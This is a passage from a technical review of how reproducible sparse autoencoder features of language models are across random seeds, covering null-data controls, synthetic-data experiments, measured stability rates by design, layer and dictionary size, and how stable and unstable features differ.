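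Paulo and Belrose think the shared seed probably affected a study by Balagansky and colleagues, who matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers. Some agreement between layers would not be surprising, because each layer of a language model adds to the output of the one before, but the shared seed makes it hard to tell how much of the agreement comes from the model. A simple check is whether matched features tend to have the same position in both dictionaries. With independent starting values, this should happen only by chance.

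A similar problem can arise in NMF when software computes the starting point from the data. This may have happened when Cahill and colleagues ran NMF with restarts on mouse brain data.

### Choosing null data

An analyst can run the same method on null data to find out how much stability to expect without real structure. Von Luxburg describes a version that shuffles each variable separately across the samples and divides the instability on the real data by the instability on the shuffled data. A correction that takes less computation keeps the original clusterings but shuffles the cluster labels among the samples, which shows how much runs would disagree by chance with clusters of the same sizes.

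Instability scores need correcting because the usual one rises with the number of clusters fitted, even when the data contain no clusters. The proportion of ambiguous clustering (PAC) has the opposite bias, so the right correction depends on the score. In von Luxburg's experience, however, such corrections often made no difference to the result, and as of 2010 nobody had compared them thoroughly.

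Shuffling the labels would not have exposed the false clusters in the disc. The disc's shape keeps the clusters in the same place from run to run, so the real clusterings would agree much better than shuffled ones. Correcting for chance agreement does not remove this effect. The null data need to have the same shape as the real data but no clusters.

For NMF, an analyst can shuffle each gene's values across the samples. This keeps the values nonnegative and preserves each gene's distribution, but destroys the correlations between genes. Real data may then look more stable than the shuffled data just because their genes are correlated, whatever the reason. M3C's null data largely preserve the correlations but can contain negative values, so NMF cannot use them without an adjustment. With language models, researchers can shuffle the activations in the same way, or train autoencoders on a model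 with random weights.

Each kind of null data can be used to estimate the stability of only some artefacts. Suppose that 5% of the factors from shuffled data are stable. In the Bayesian calculation at the start, 5% would be the value of P(stable | artefact) only for artefacts that shuffled data can produce. A factor that reflects differences between hospitals might be stable in every run, but shuffling would remove those differences.

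Absorption has the same problem, because shuffling the activations would destroy the hierarchy that produces it. A better test would train autoencoders with many different seeds on artificial data whose general and specific features are known, like the data used by Chanin and colleagues. This would measure how often an absorbed feature recurs and whether it is less stable than a correct one.

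## Can real structure produce unstable factors?

Real factors can fail to recur from one run to the next. A dictionary may be too small to hold them all, or two runs may describe the same structure with different directions. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers study this problem with artificial data. They choose the true features, train autoencoders on mixtures of them and check which ones the autoencoders recover. Researchers can then measure how often a real factor is stable, which they cannot do with restarts on real data.

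### Dictionaries of the right and wrong size

Song and colleagues drew true directions at random and made each sample by adding a few of them with random strengths. They trained autoencoders with different seeds on 50,000 of these samples. They compared pairs of runs using PW-MCC, the average cosine between features matched one to one, and compared each run with the true directions using a truth score based on the same matching.

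| Dictionary | True features | Learned features | Active per sample | Truth score | PW-MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, TopK | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.97 | similar |
| Right size, standard | 16 | 16 | 3 | 0.63 | similar |
| Too large, TopK | 80 | 160 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Too small, TopK | 800 | 80 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When the dictionary had the right size, runs agreed with one another about as well as they agreed with the ground truth. But the 0.63 overstates how much the standard design, which uses an L1 penalty, recovered, because the data had only eight dimensions. In eight dimensions, even two unrelated sets of 16 random directions match with an average cosine of about 0.6.

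The scores for the small dictionary also overstate how well it did. In a version with 20-dimensional data, Song and colleagues obtained 0.74 against the truth and 0.62 between runs. Random directions would score a little under 0.7 against the truth, because each learned feature can be matched to any of 800 true ones, and a little over 0.5 between runs.

With the large dictionary, the runs found the true features but agreed less well with one another. Song and colleagues attribute this to selection ambiguity, where several learned features match the same true feature about equally well and different runs select different ones. Suppose there are two true features at right angles and the dictionary has room for three. One run learns two copies of the first and one of the second, and another run does the opposite. Both runs recover both true features, but one-to-one matching has to pair a spare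 copy of the first with a spare copy of the second, at a cosine of 0. PW-MCC is then 2/3, whereas nearest-neighbour matching would give 1.

In a test with 40 true features and 160 learned ones, well over 40 of the learned features closely matched a true feature, so some were near-copies of each other.

The two scores also average over different numbers of pairs. With 80 true features and 160 learned ones, the truth score covers only the best 80 matches, while PW-MCC covers all 160. Suppose both runs recovered every true feature with a cosine of 0.95 and their errors were unrelated. The matching features in the two runs would then have a cosine of about 0.95², or 0.90. If the other 80 pairs averaged 0.64, PW-MCC would be 0.77. The gap between 0.95 and 0.77 could therefore come largely from the surplus features.

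### Rare features

In language, a few words and ideas are very common and most are rare. Song and colleagues imitated this by dividing 800 true features into ten groups of 80, with the most common group appearing ten times as often as the rarest. The dictionary had room for 80 features. The number of learned features per group rose faster than the group's frequency, roughly as the frequency to the power 1.4. By that formula, the most common group gets about 37 learned features and the rarest fewer than two. The truth score was also higher for the common groups.

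The loss function explains much of this. Leaving out a feature adds to the reconstruction error only when the feature is present, so learning a common feature reduces the total error more than learning a rare one of the same strength. When many features are equally rare, the starting values may decide which of them a run learns. If the dictionary has room for only five of 100 such features and each run learns a random five, a feature found in one run has a 5% chance of appearing in the next. Gerasimov and colleagues would label it unstable, although it is as real as any other.

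Song and colleagues also tried a longer tail, with 400,000 true features in 50,000 groups. In dictionaries of 1,000 features, pairs that were active more often were more alike across runs. The link was weak in dictionaries of 80 or 160 features and strongest in those of 10,000, probably because a tiny dictionary learns few features reliably, even common ones. The link was also weak in some experiments with ten groups, and nearly disappeared when the frequencies were most unequal.

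A dictionary of the right size can still miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active in an average sample, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 features and the right average sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) recovered almost none. BatchTopK found only three with a cosine above 0.8.

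Korznikov and colleagues then let the feature frequencies range from about three in a million samples to six in a hundred. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Yet all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not reveal the difference. The study compared each dictionary with the true features, not with dictionaries from other seeds. A comparison across restarts would make a rare feature look unstable if only some runs found it, and would miss the feature entirely if no run did.

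Recovery was also fragile in other experiments with planted features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that autoencoders generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, used larger artificial datasets with correlated, hierarchical features. The matching pursuit autoencoder improved its reconstruction by using the noise that overlapping features create, without learning the true features.

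### Can agreement between runs stand in for the truth?

Song and colleagues conclude from their experiments that PW-MCC is a justifiable proxy for the truth score when the true features are unknown, and that in practice it is a lower bound on that score. This holds if runs make independent errors. Two features that each have a cosine of c with the truth then have a cosine of only about c² with each other, as in the calculation for the large dictionary, so high agreement requires high accuracy.

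Runs that share an error can match one another better than they match the truth. If every run made the absorption error described earlier, learning "begins with S" correctly but tilting "short" halfway towards it, PW-MCC would be 1, while the truth score would be (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85. In the experiments that support the proxy, the true features were independent or came in groups, but no feature always implied another, so nothing in the data favoured this error.

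Even in those experiments, agreement could change without any change in accuracy. Song and colleagues divided 800 equally common features into 1, 10, 50 or 100 groups and drew each sample's active features from a single group. PW-MCC rose steadily from 0.62 to 0.67 as the number of groups increased, but the truth score stayed between 0.74 and 0.75, so an analyst who saw only PW-MCC would have thought the features were improving.

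Neither score measures completeness. If 80 learned features matched 80 of the 800 true ones perfectly in every run, both scores would be 1, although 720 features would be missing. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean that runs consistently find an incomplete set. They recommend using PW-MCC to choose k, the number of active features per input, because in one test the truth score peaked at the correct value of 8. However, they report truth scores for that test, not PW-MCC, so it does not show that an analyst without the truth would have chosen 8.

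Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. The large dictionary had a PW-MCC of 0.77 and a truth score of 0.95, while the standard design in the right-size setting scored about 0.63 on both. The average matched cosine of about 0.80 on Pythia-160M therefore can't be used to estimate how many features are correct. PW-MCC can reveal errors that differ between runs only if the analyst can rule out spare features as the cause of low agreement.

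### Features that share a plane

Even a dictionary of the right size may have no single correct set of directions. For example, the position of every dot in an evenly spaced circle can be described with three arrows from the centre, using only nonnegative strengths. Arrows to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock are enough, because every dot lies between two of them or on one of them. Arrows to 2, 6 and 10 o'clock work just as well. Each of these is 60 degrees from the nearest arrows in the first set, a cosine of 0.5, so no arrow counts as recovered at a cutoff of 0.7. Neither set is favoured, because neither the plane nor the ring of dots has preferred axes.

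Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar case with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrestricted directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each sample was the sum of eight features. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 unrestricted features accurately and in nearly every run. The learned features matched to the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs and resembled the true ones much less closely. As a group, though, they spanned similar subspaces in different runs, with an overlap clearly above chance. The two kinds of feature differed in the same way with other subspace sizes and other numbers of active features. Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem does not guarantee a unique solution here, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

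Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain why only a quarter reappeared. At a cutoff of 0.7, or 46 degrees on either side, a direction matches about a quarter of the circle. If the other run's features pointed in random directions within the plane, a single feature would match a quarter of the time, and at least one of 20 would match more than 99% of the time. The learned features must therefore have bunched around very few directions or pointed partly out of the plane, which would mean that the runs recovered the plane only approximately.

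The data also contained evidence of the 20 individual true features. Unlike an even ring of dots, the data favoured particular directions, because samples with only one true feature active could occupy just 20 positions in the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues took samples in which exactly one unstable learned feature was active, subtracted the rest of the reconstruction and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres matched the true features substantially better than the learned features had. This is a diagnostic rather than a practical method, because it requires knowing how many features to look for. When the researchers put the improved directions into the dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve, so reconstructing the data well did not require finding the true features.

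### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts in language models seem to form rings and other curves. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that varied mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, the year or the temperature. The days formed a circle and the years a helix, shapes the researchers call manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from one value to the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which is evidence that the model uses the shape.

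An autoencoder can represent a circle with a few features that together span its plane, like the three arrows, or with features that tile the circle, each active on only one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different starting values may lead to different but equally valid sets of features, because the arrows can rotate and the boundaries between tiles can shift.

How much instability this causes depends on the shape and the number of features. If 12 directions are evenly spaced around a flat circle, even the worst rotation between runs leaves each one within 15 degrees of a counterpart. Their cosine similarity is then at least about 0.97, so every feature would pass a stability cutoff of 0.7. Tiling could explain features that fail this cutoff only if there were fewer directions or the curve bent through more dimensions.

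To see which representation autoencoders learn, Bhalla and colleagues trained five designs on Llama's activations. No small group of features accounted for a whole manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as they added features, well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. For the years, many features responded to the last digit, so they became active once a decade, while others carried information about the decade itself. Inspecting one of these features alone would not reveal that the years form a helix.

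They also built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Even when no compact set of features represented a shape, they could recover it by grouping features according to which tended to activate together or exclude one another. The structure was therefore present in the dictionary as a whole, though not in any single feature.

Their most relevant evidence on stability comes from comparing dictionaries of different designs. The dictionaries' directions were only weakly similar, but their activations on a given manifold aligned strongly. This fits the argument, although inputs that vary mainly in one respect may make any features that respond to them look alike. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of the random seed. A direct test would retrain one design with many seeds and check whether features on known manifolds reappear less often than others.

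*PhysSAE* (2026) tested the effect of changing the seed on networks that solve physics equations. Autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds had a mean matched cosine of only about 0.35. The study's measure of causal localisation remained stable, but this was tested by changing the network's seed. The results therefore do not show that autoencoders with different features locate the causes in the same place.

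### What to conclude from an unstable factor

If many real factors are unstable, failure to recur is weak evidence against a factor. In the earlier invented example, there are 500 real factors and 500 artefacts, and 5% of the artefacts are stable. If 90% of the real factors are stable, the unstable group contains 50 real factors and 475 artefacts, so an unstable factor has a less than 10% chance of being real. If only 40% of the real factors are stable, because many are rare or share a subspace, the unstable group contains 300 real factors and that chance rises to 39%. The chance that a stable factor is real changes much less, from 95% to 89%.

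When a direction is unstable, the data and the method do not reliably lead to it, so a researcher who interprets it or builds an intervention on it cannot expect another run to produce it. Instability does not settle whether the direction describes anything real, and the answer may differ from feature to feature. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their experiment demonstrates one possible cause of instability but does not prove that this cause explains every unstable feature in a real model.

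Further runs can help separate the causes. If a feature is unstable because it is rare, a larger dictionary or more examples of it should make it recur more often. If it belongs to a shared subspace, the subspace should recur even when the feature does not. If it is a spare copy, it will usually have a close neighbour in its own dictionary. An accident of the starting values would normally fail all of these tests, but so would a real feature that is still too rare for the larger dictionary to learn.

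## How many sparse autoencoder features reappear under a different training seed?

The first comparisons between seeds found high agreement. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on layer 6 of the language model GPT-2 small. Autoencoders trained from two different seeds learned similar features, as measured by nearest-neighbour cosine similarity. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared autoencoders of the same size on layer 8 of the same model and found that 94% of the features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Both groups used the older autoencoder design, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty.

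Agreement between seeds also depended on the training objective. Braun and colleagues trained some autoencoders only to preserve the language model's predictions, without requiring them to reconstruct its activations. These learned quite different features under different seeds. When the loss also required the activations in later layers to stay the same, the features were again similar across seeds.

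### The main measurements

Most later studies used TopK autoencoders and found less agreement. Paulo and Belrose trained theirs on the output of a feedforward network, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. They counted a feature as shared only if both its encoder vector and its decoder direction matched across runs. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared 30% of their features. Two trained on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features each and 8 billion tokens of training text, shared 42%.

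Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia-160M. With nine runs in total, about 35% of the features in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in any given run, only about 1% (0.58⁸) would have been absent from all eight. Features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

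Gerasimov and colleagues found the same division, in more detail, in 96 autoencoders. Each had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token, and was trained on layer 7 GPT-2 activations from a billion tokens. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The remaining 38% fell in between. The average probability of a feature reappearing in another run was about 0.75.

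Song and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between matched features (PW-MCC), not the share of features that match. Their best TopK autoencoders reached 0.82 on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and 0.79 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Lim and colleagues trained three autoencoders at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70m. With 64 active features per token, 64% of all features had a match in both other runs, but with 256 active features per token, only 3% did.

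Delisle and Tan (2026) studied the widest range of models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained smaller TopK dictionaries, with four features per dimension, on the middle layers of ten models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 70B. Between 44% and 68% of live features had a match in another run.

| Study | Model and layer | Features | Runs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
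| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward network | about 131,000 | 2 | Shared, by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth feedforward network | 32,768 | 2 | Shared, by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, sixth feedforward network | 32,768 | 9 | Found in only one run | about 35% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 16,384 | 3 | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
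| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 65,536 | 2 | PW-MCC | 0.79 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 96 | Match in at least 95%, or at most 5%, of other runs | 52% stable, 10% unstable |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 8,192 | 3 | Match in both other runs | 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, 3% at k = 256 |
| Delisle and Tan | Ten models, middle layer | 4 per dimension | 2 or more | Match in another run, live features only | 44% to 68% |

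Most of these studies kept the training data in the same order in every run. Lim and colleagues caution that this probably makes features easier to match. Runs that also shuffle the text might therefore agree less, but Lim and colleagues did not test this.

### Why the rates are not directly comparable

Studies define "stable" differently. Lim and colleagues require a match in both of two other runs, while Gerasimov and colleagues require a match in at least 91 out of 95. A feature that returns in 90% of new runs would meet the first criterion 81% of the time and the second only about 3% of the time. The 52% from Gerasimov and colleagues is therefore a stricter count than the 64% from Lim and colleagues. The average reappearance probability of 0.75 is the better figure to compare with a match rate between two runs.

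An average cosine is harder to convert into a share of stable features. Song and colleagues found that about 83% of the matched pairs from their Pythia-160M dictionaries had a cosine of at least 0.58. Given this distribution, the average can reach 0.82 only if at least 54% of the pairs are above the usual cutoff of 0.7, so the share that would pass is between 54% and 83%. Results from Lim and colleagues, who also trained autoencoders on Pythia-160M, at layer 6, provide a rough check. Their average nearest-neighbour cosine was 0.80 and 67% of their features were stable, so the two figures can describe much the same level of agreement.

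The agreement that Paulo and Belrose found between runs is low even after allowing for such differences. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries of the same size on layer 7 of Pythia-160M and found that about 10% of the features were unstable, whereas Paulo and Belrose found 35% in only one run. Training length cannot explain the gap, since Paulo and Belrose trained for longer, which normally raises agreement. Their matching rule was stricter because it included the encoder, but this probably explains only part of the gap, as encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated. They also studied the output of a feedforward network, while Gerasimov and colleagues studied the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. When Paulo and Belrose compared the two locations, the feedforward features agreed better in GPT-2 and in SmolLM, another small model, but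 not in Pythia.

Dead features further complicate the comparison because Delisle and Tan exclude them, while Lim and colleagues divide by the whole dictionary, which includes them. Small differences within one study also mean little. In a separate comparison of dictionary sizes, Gerasimov and colleagues report 45% stable and 8% unstable features for the same model, layer and dictionary size as their main experiment.

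### Dictionary size and depth

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less across seeds on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues tried three dictionary sizes at several layers of three models, and larger dictionaries agreed less in some cases and more in others. The table shows the share of unstable features in some of these settings.

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
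|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22% | 16% | 9% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 14% | 11% | 5% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6% | 10% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2% |

Two opposing effects could produce this pattern. A larger dictionary has room for features that small dictionaries learn only in some runs, which raises agreement. It also learns rarer features and may contain duplicates, both of which lower agreement. The jump to 47% in Pythia-160M is too abrupt for either effect to explain convincingly. Dead features may be responsible, since they would have no match in other runs.

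Layer depth mattered more than dictionary size in GPT-2, where the share of unstable features in the smallest dictionaries fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10. This share also fell with depth in Gemma-2-2B and, less regularly, in Pythia-160M. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and less overlap in the earliest layers and the last layer. A single stability rate for a language model is therefore misleading without the layer it was measured at.

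### The number of active features

Raising k in a TopK autoencoder improves reconstruction but usually makes the features less reproducible. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, the share of stable features fell from 62% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 80, while the share of unstable features rose from 5% to 12%. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend. Song and colleagues tried values of k from 20 to 640 and found the highest agreement at k = 20 on Pythia-160M, but at k = 80 on Gemma-2-2B.

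The collapse at k = 256 in Lim and colleagues' experiments was much more abrupt. After a billion tokens, 69% of the features were dead, compared with 1.4% at k = 128 and 0.2% at k = 64. Dead features do not fully explain the collapse, because only about 16% of the live ones were stable. The cutoff of 0.7 was not the main problem either. When Lim and colleagues set a new cutoff for each k from the similarities between randomly chosen features, the share of matches at k = 256 rose only to between 13% and 15%, compared with 66% to 84% at the other two settings.

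They do not identify the cause. The autoencoder may hardly have been sparse any more. Pythia-70m's activation vectors have only 512 entries, and the autoencoder could use 256 directions to rebuild each one, so many different dictionaries could probably rebuild them well. The spark condition, which the uniqueness theorem for sparse dictionaries requires, is also at its limit here, because 2k (twice 256) equals the number of dimensions.

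### Training length

Longer training made dictionaries more alike in every study that varied training length. Lim and colleagues, using k = 64, found that among features that matched in both other runs or in neither, the share that matched in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share was still rising at the end, though more and more slowly. Further training therefore mainly helped features that already returned in some runs.

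Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK design with about 16,000 features on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, so a researcher who stops training when the reconstruction error levels off may stop long before the features are stable. The reference had ten times as much data as the 50-million-token run, so the 29% does not measure agreement between equally trained runs.

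Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, as a dataset grows, training on a fixed fraction of it leads to the same dictionary as training on all of it if the loss has only one best dictionary and the training finds it. The plateau at 8% suggests that at least one of these conditions fails for some features, but it does not show which.

### Feature frequency

Features that are active more often tend to be more reproducible, as researchers expected from the experiments with artificial data. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs from their Pythia-160M autoencoders by how often both features were active. The rarest group, active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million, had an average cosine similarity of 0.51. The average rose from 0.74 to 0.89 across the next three groups and reached 0.96 for the 33 pairs active on more than 26,700 tokens per million. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found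 that stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%.

Frequency is nevertheless a poor way to tell which individual features will return. Among the features Lim and colleagues analysed, a randomly chosen stable feature was more frequent than a randomly chosen unstable one 61% of the time in Pythia-70m and 49% in GPT-2 small, where guessing would give 50%. Their results differ from Song and colleagues' partly because they excluded features active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million, and Song and colleagues found the lowest agreement among such features. Paulo and Belrose found that the most active features returned in all eight other runs and the least active in none, but many features without a counterpart were still more active than the average feature that always returned.

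### Is TopK less stable than ReLU with an L1 penalty?

Paulo and Belrose compared designs on GPT-2 and found that ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more across seeds than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. The same was true of Gated autoencoders, which also use an L1 penalty but compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Gerasimov and colleagues reached the same conclusion about ReLU. Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia-160M, where TopK scored 0.82, Gated 0.74 and ReLU with L1 0.47.

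The early reports of high agreement fit the first view, because their dictionaries used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also pointed out that the early dictionaries were smaller than theirs. But of the 46,080 features Braun and colleagues started with, about 26,000 were still alive after training, not far below the 32,768 in Paulo and Belrose's Pythia-160M dictionaries. So the design probably mattered more than the size.

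Worse reconstruction could itself improve stability, since dictionaries that represent only the easiest patterns have less room to differ between seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 results allow a comparison at similar reconstruction quality, measured by explained variance, which is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces.

| Design | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
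|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

At about the same number of active features, ReLU was far more stable than TopK but reconstructed the activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but reconstruction quality explains only part of the difference in stability. ReLU with 91 active features and TopK with 32 had nearly the same explained variance, and 76% of ReLU's features were stable, against 62% of TopK's, although ReLU needed almost three times as many active features to reach that quality. JumpReLU with 93 active features matched the reconstruction of TopK with 80 and was also more stable.

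Tuning does not obviously explain why Song and colleagues found the opposite. They tried six sparsity settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, which should have given every design a fair chance. On Pythia-160M, however, TopK scored best at the smallest k they tried and ReLU at the strongest penalty, so a wider search might have raised both scores. They did not match the designs on reconstruction quality or on the number of active features.

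Dead features are a more likely explanation. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU autoencoders had more dead features than TopK, which lowered their PW-MCC. If the live ReLU features matched as well as TopK features, with an average cosine of 0.82, and pairs of dead features averaged 0.1, about 48% of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the score down to 0.47. That is a lot, but about 44% of the features had died in the ReLU autoencoder of Braun and colleagues. By contrast, at most 0.6% of the ReLU features of Gerasimov and colleagues were unstable, so hardly any can have been dead. The two groups were probably comparing TopK with ReLU dictionaries that had very different shares of dead features. Recalculating the scores of Song and colleagues for live features only would test this.

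Delisle and Tan give a reason why an L1 penalty could make some features more reproducible. In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector become extremely large on certain tokens. In the middle layers of their ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. An autoencoder can represent this direction with one feature of strength 1, or with two features at 45 degrees on opposite sides of it, each of strength about 0.71, whose sideways parts cancel. Such a pair exists in every plane that contains the direction, and TopK does not favour any of these solutions over the others as long as it has active features to spare. An L1 penalty favours the single feature because the penalty is 1 for that feature and 1.41 for the pair.

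To test this, they added an L1 penalty to TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and looked at the 50 features whose removal most harmed the language model's predictions. The share of these that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with little change in the average number of active features (64.0 to 63.5) or in the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction. Across eight models, between 95% and 100% of the 50 most important features recurred with ReLU and L1, compared with 6% to 90% with TopK. In Pythia-160M, the model that Song and colleagues used, 97% recurred with ReLU and 9% with TopK.

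The features that divide up the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so they cannot explain the whole gap between 81% and 52% in GPT-2. A similar ambiguity in other directions might explain it, but Delisle and Tan did not test that. On present evidence, an L1 penalty probably makes live features more reproducible, and the ranking by Song and colleagues mainly reflects how much of each dictionary the training used.

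### A useful decomposition or an attainable standard?

Paulo and Belrose regard an autoencoder as a useful decomposition, not a universal list of features. They add that autoencoders seem to diverge as scale increases. Later measurements only partly support this. Gerasimov and colleagues found fewer unstable features in dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B than in those for the much smaller GPT-2, and larger dictionaries sometimes agreed better across seeds.

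Leask and colleagues argue for the same view without relying on disagreement between seeds. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close neighbour in a dictionary of 768. Adding these to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%, so it had been missing real information. Larger dictionaries also merge features. A small one might have separate features for "blue" and "square", while a large one has a single feature for "blue square" because this uses fewer active features. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a large dictionary, it broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts such as science, famous people and German. In the same study, 94% of features recurred between dictionaries of equal size, so most features can recur across seeds even though the list changes with dictionary size.

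Song and colleagues accept that perfect universality is hard to reach on real data, but they see consistency as a standard researchers can work towards. If features recur, one group can reuse another's feature labels, and researchers can check a circuit built from features in a new dictionary. Consistency also matters when the training data are private, because outsiders cannot check the explanations against the data. Song and colleagues also argue that even if features are only a practical decomposition, the decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable.

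Agreement between seeds depends on both the training settings and what the language model has learned. Changing k alone moved it from 64% to 3% in the experiments of Lim and colleagues, and the stable share collapsed when Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Even in the best TopK dictionaries of Song and colleagues, about 2,700 feature pairs, or 17%, had a cosine below 0.58. High average agreement is a reason to trust the training procedure, but anyone who relies on a particular feature still has to check whether it reappears.

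Song and colleagues call for routine reporting of PW-MCC, ideally broken down by feature frequency. A single score would still not show the differences that make the existing studies hard to compare. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports three measures: the average nearest-neighbour cosine, the share of features with a cosine above 0.7, and the share that also requires the encoders to agree. Li suggests adding the share of matched pairs in which removing either feature has the same effect on the model's output. In the image model DINOv2, this share was higher at layer 11 than at layer 6.

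## How do the features that reappear differ from those that do not?

In GPT-2, features that recur across seeds contribute much more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than features that do not recur. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two groups using their 96 autoencoders, in which about 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. The groups also respond to different kinds of text and lie in different parts of activation space.

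### Removing features

Gerasimov and colleagues switched off sets of stable and unstable features and measured the damage. Stable features are active more than twice as often as unstable ones, so switching off equal numbers would have made the comparison unfair. For every N stable features they switched off 4N unstable ones, drawing both sets at random and repeating each draw ten times. At the average frequencies, the 4N unstable features are active about 1.6 times as often in total as the N stable ones. The extra activity also makes some allowance for stable features reaching high strengths more often.

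After removing features, they measured how much of the variance the reconstruction still explained. They then replaced GPT-2's activations at layer 7 with this reconstruction, ran the remaining layers and measured how well the model predicted the next token. On both measures, removing unstable features did little harm, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more.

Unstable features also make up only about three of the 64 features active on an average token. There are about 1,600 of them, each active on 0.18% of tokens. The roughly 8,550 stable features account for about 38 of the 64, and features between the two extremes account for the rest.

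Unstable features can still be useful. When Ghosh and colleagues trained an autoencoder on only 5 million tokens, 2% of its features had a strict match in their fully trained reference. Yet its reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, and its best single features identified known concepts about as accurately as the reference's. Most of this performance must have come from features without a strict match. The small effect of unstable features in GPT-2 may therefore depend on training the autoencoder long enough for the most useful features to recur.

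### Word fragments and phrases

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the variety of tokens that activate a feature by their entropy,

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v),

where π(v) is the share of the feature's activations that fall on token v. A feature that is active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that is active equally often on 20 tokens has an entropy of about 3. Both groups include features with low and high entropy. The unstable ones range from punctuation and formatting to short fragments of words, and the stable ones from single words and close synonyms to broader concepts that many different words can express.

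Stable features were also about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect detection score, which measures the accuracy of an automatic explanation. A language model, Qwen3-32B, read 15 passages chosen to show when a feature is active and wrote a short description of the pattern. It then used the description to predict which of 14 other passages would activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

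The next table shows how often certain words appeared in the explanations, for features with a detection score above 0.7.

| Word in the explanation | Reappears in under 5% of runs | 5% to 10% | 90% to 95% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
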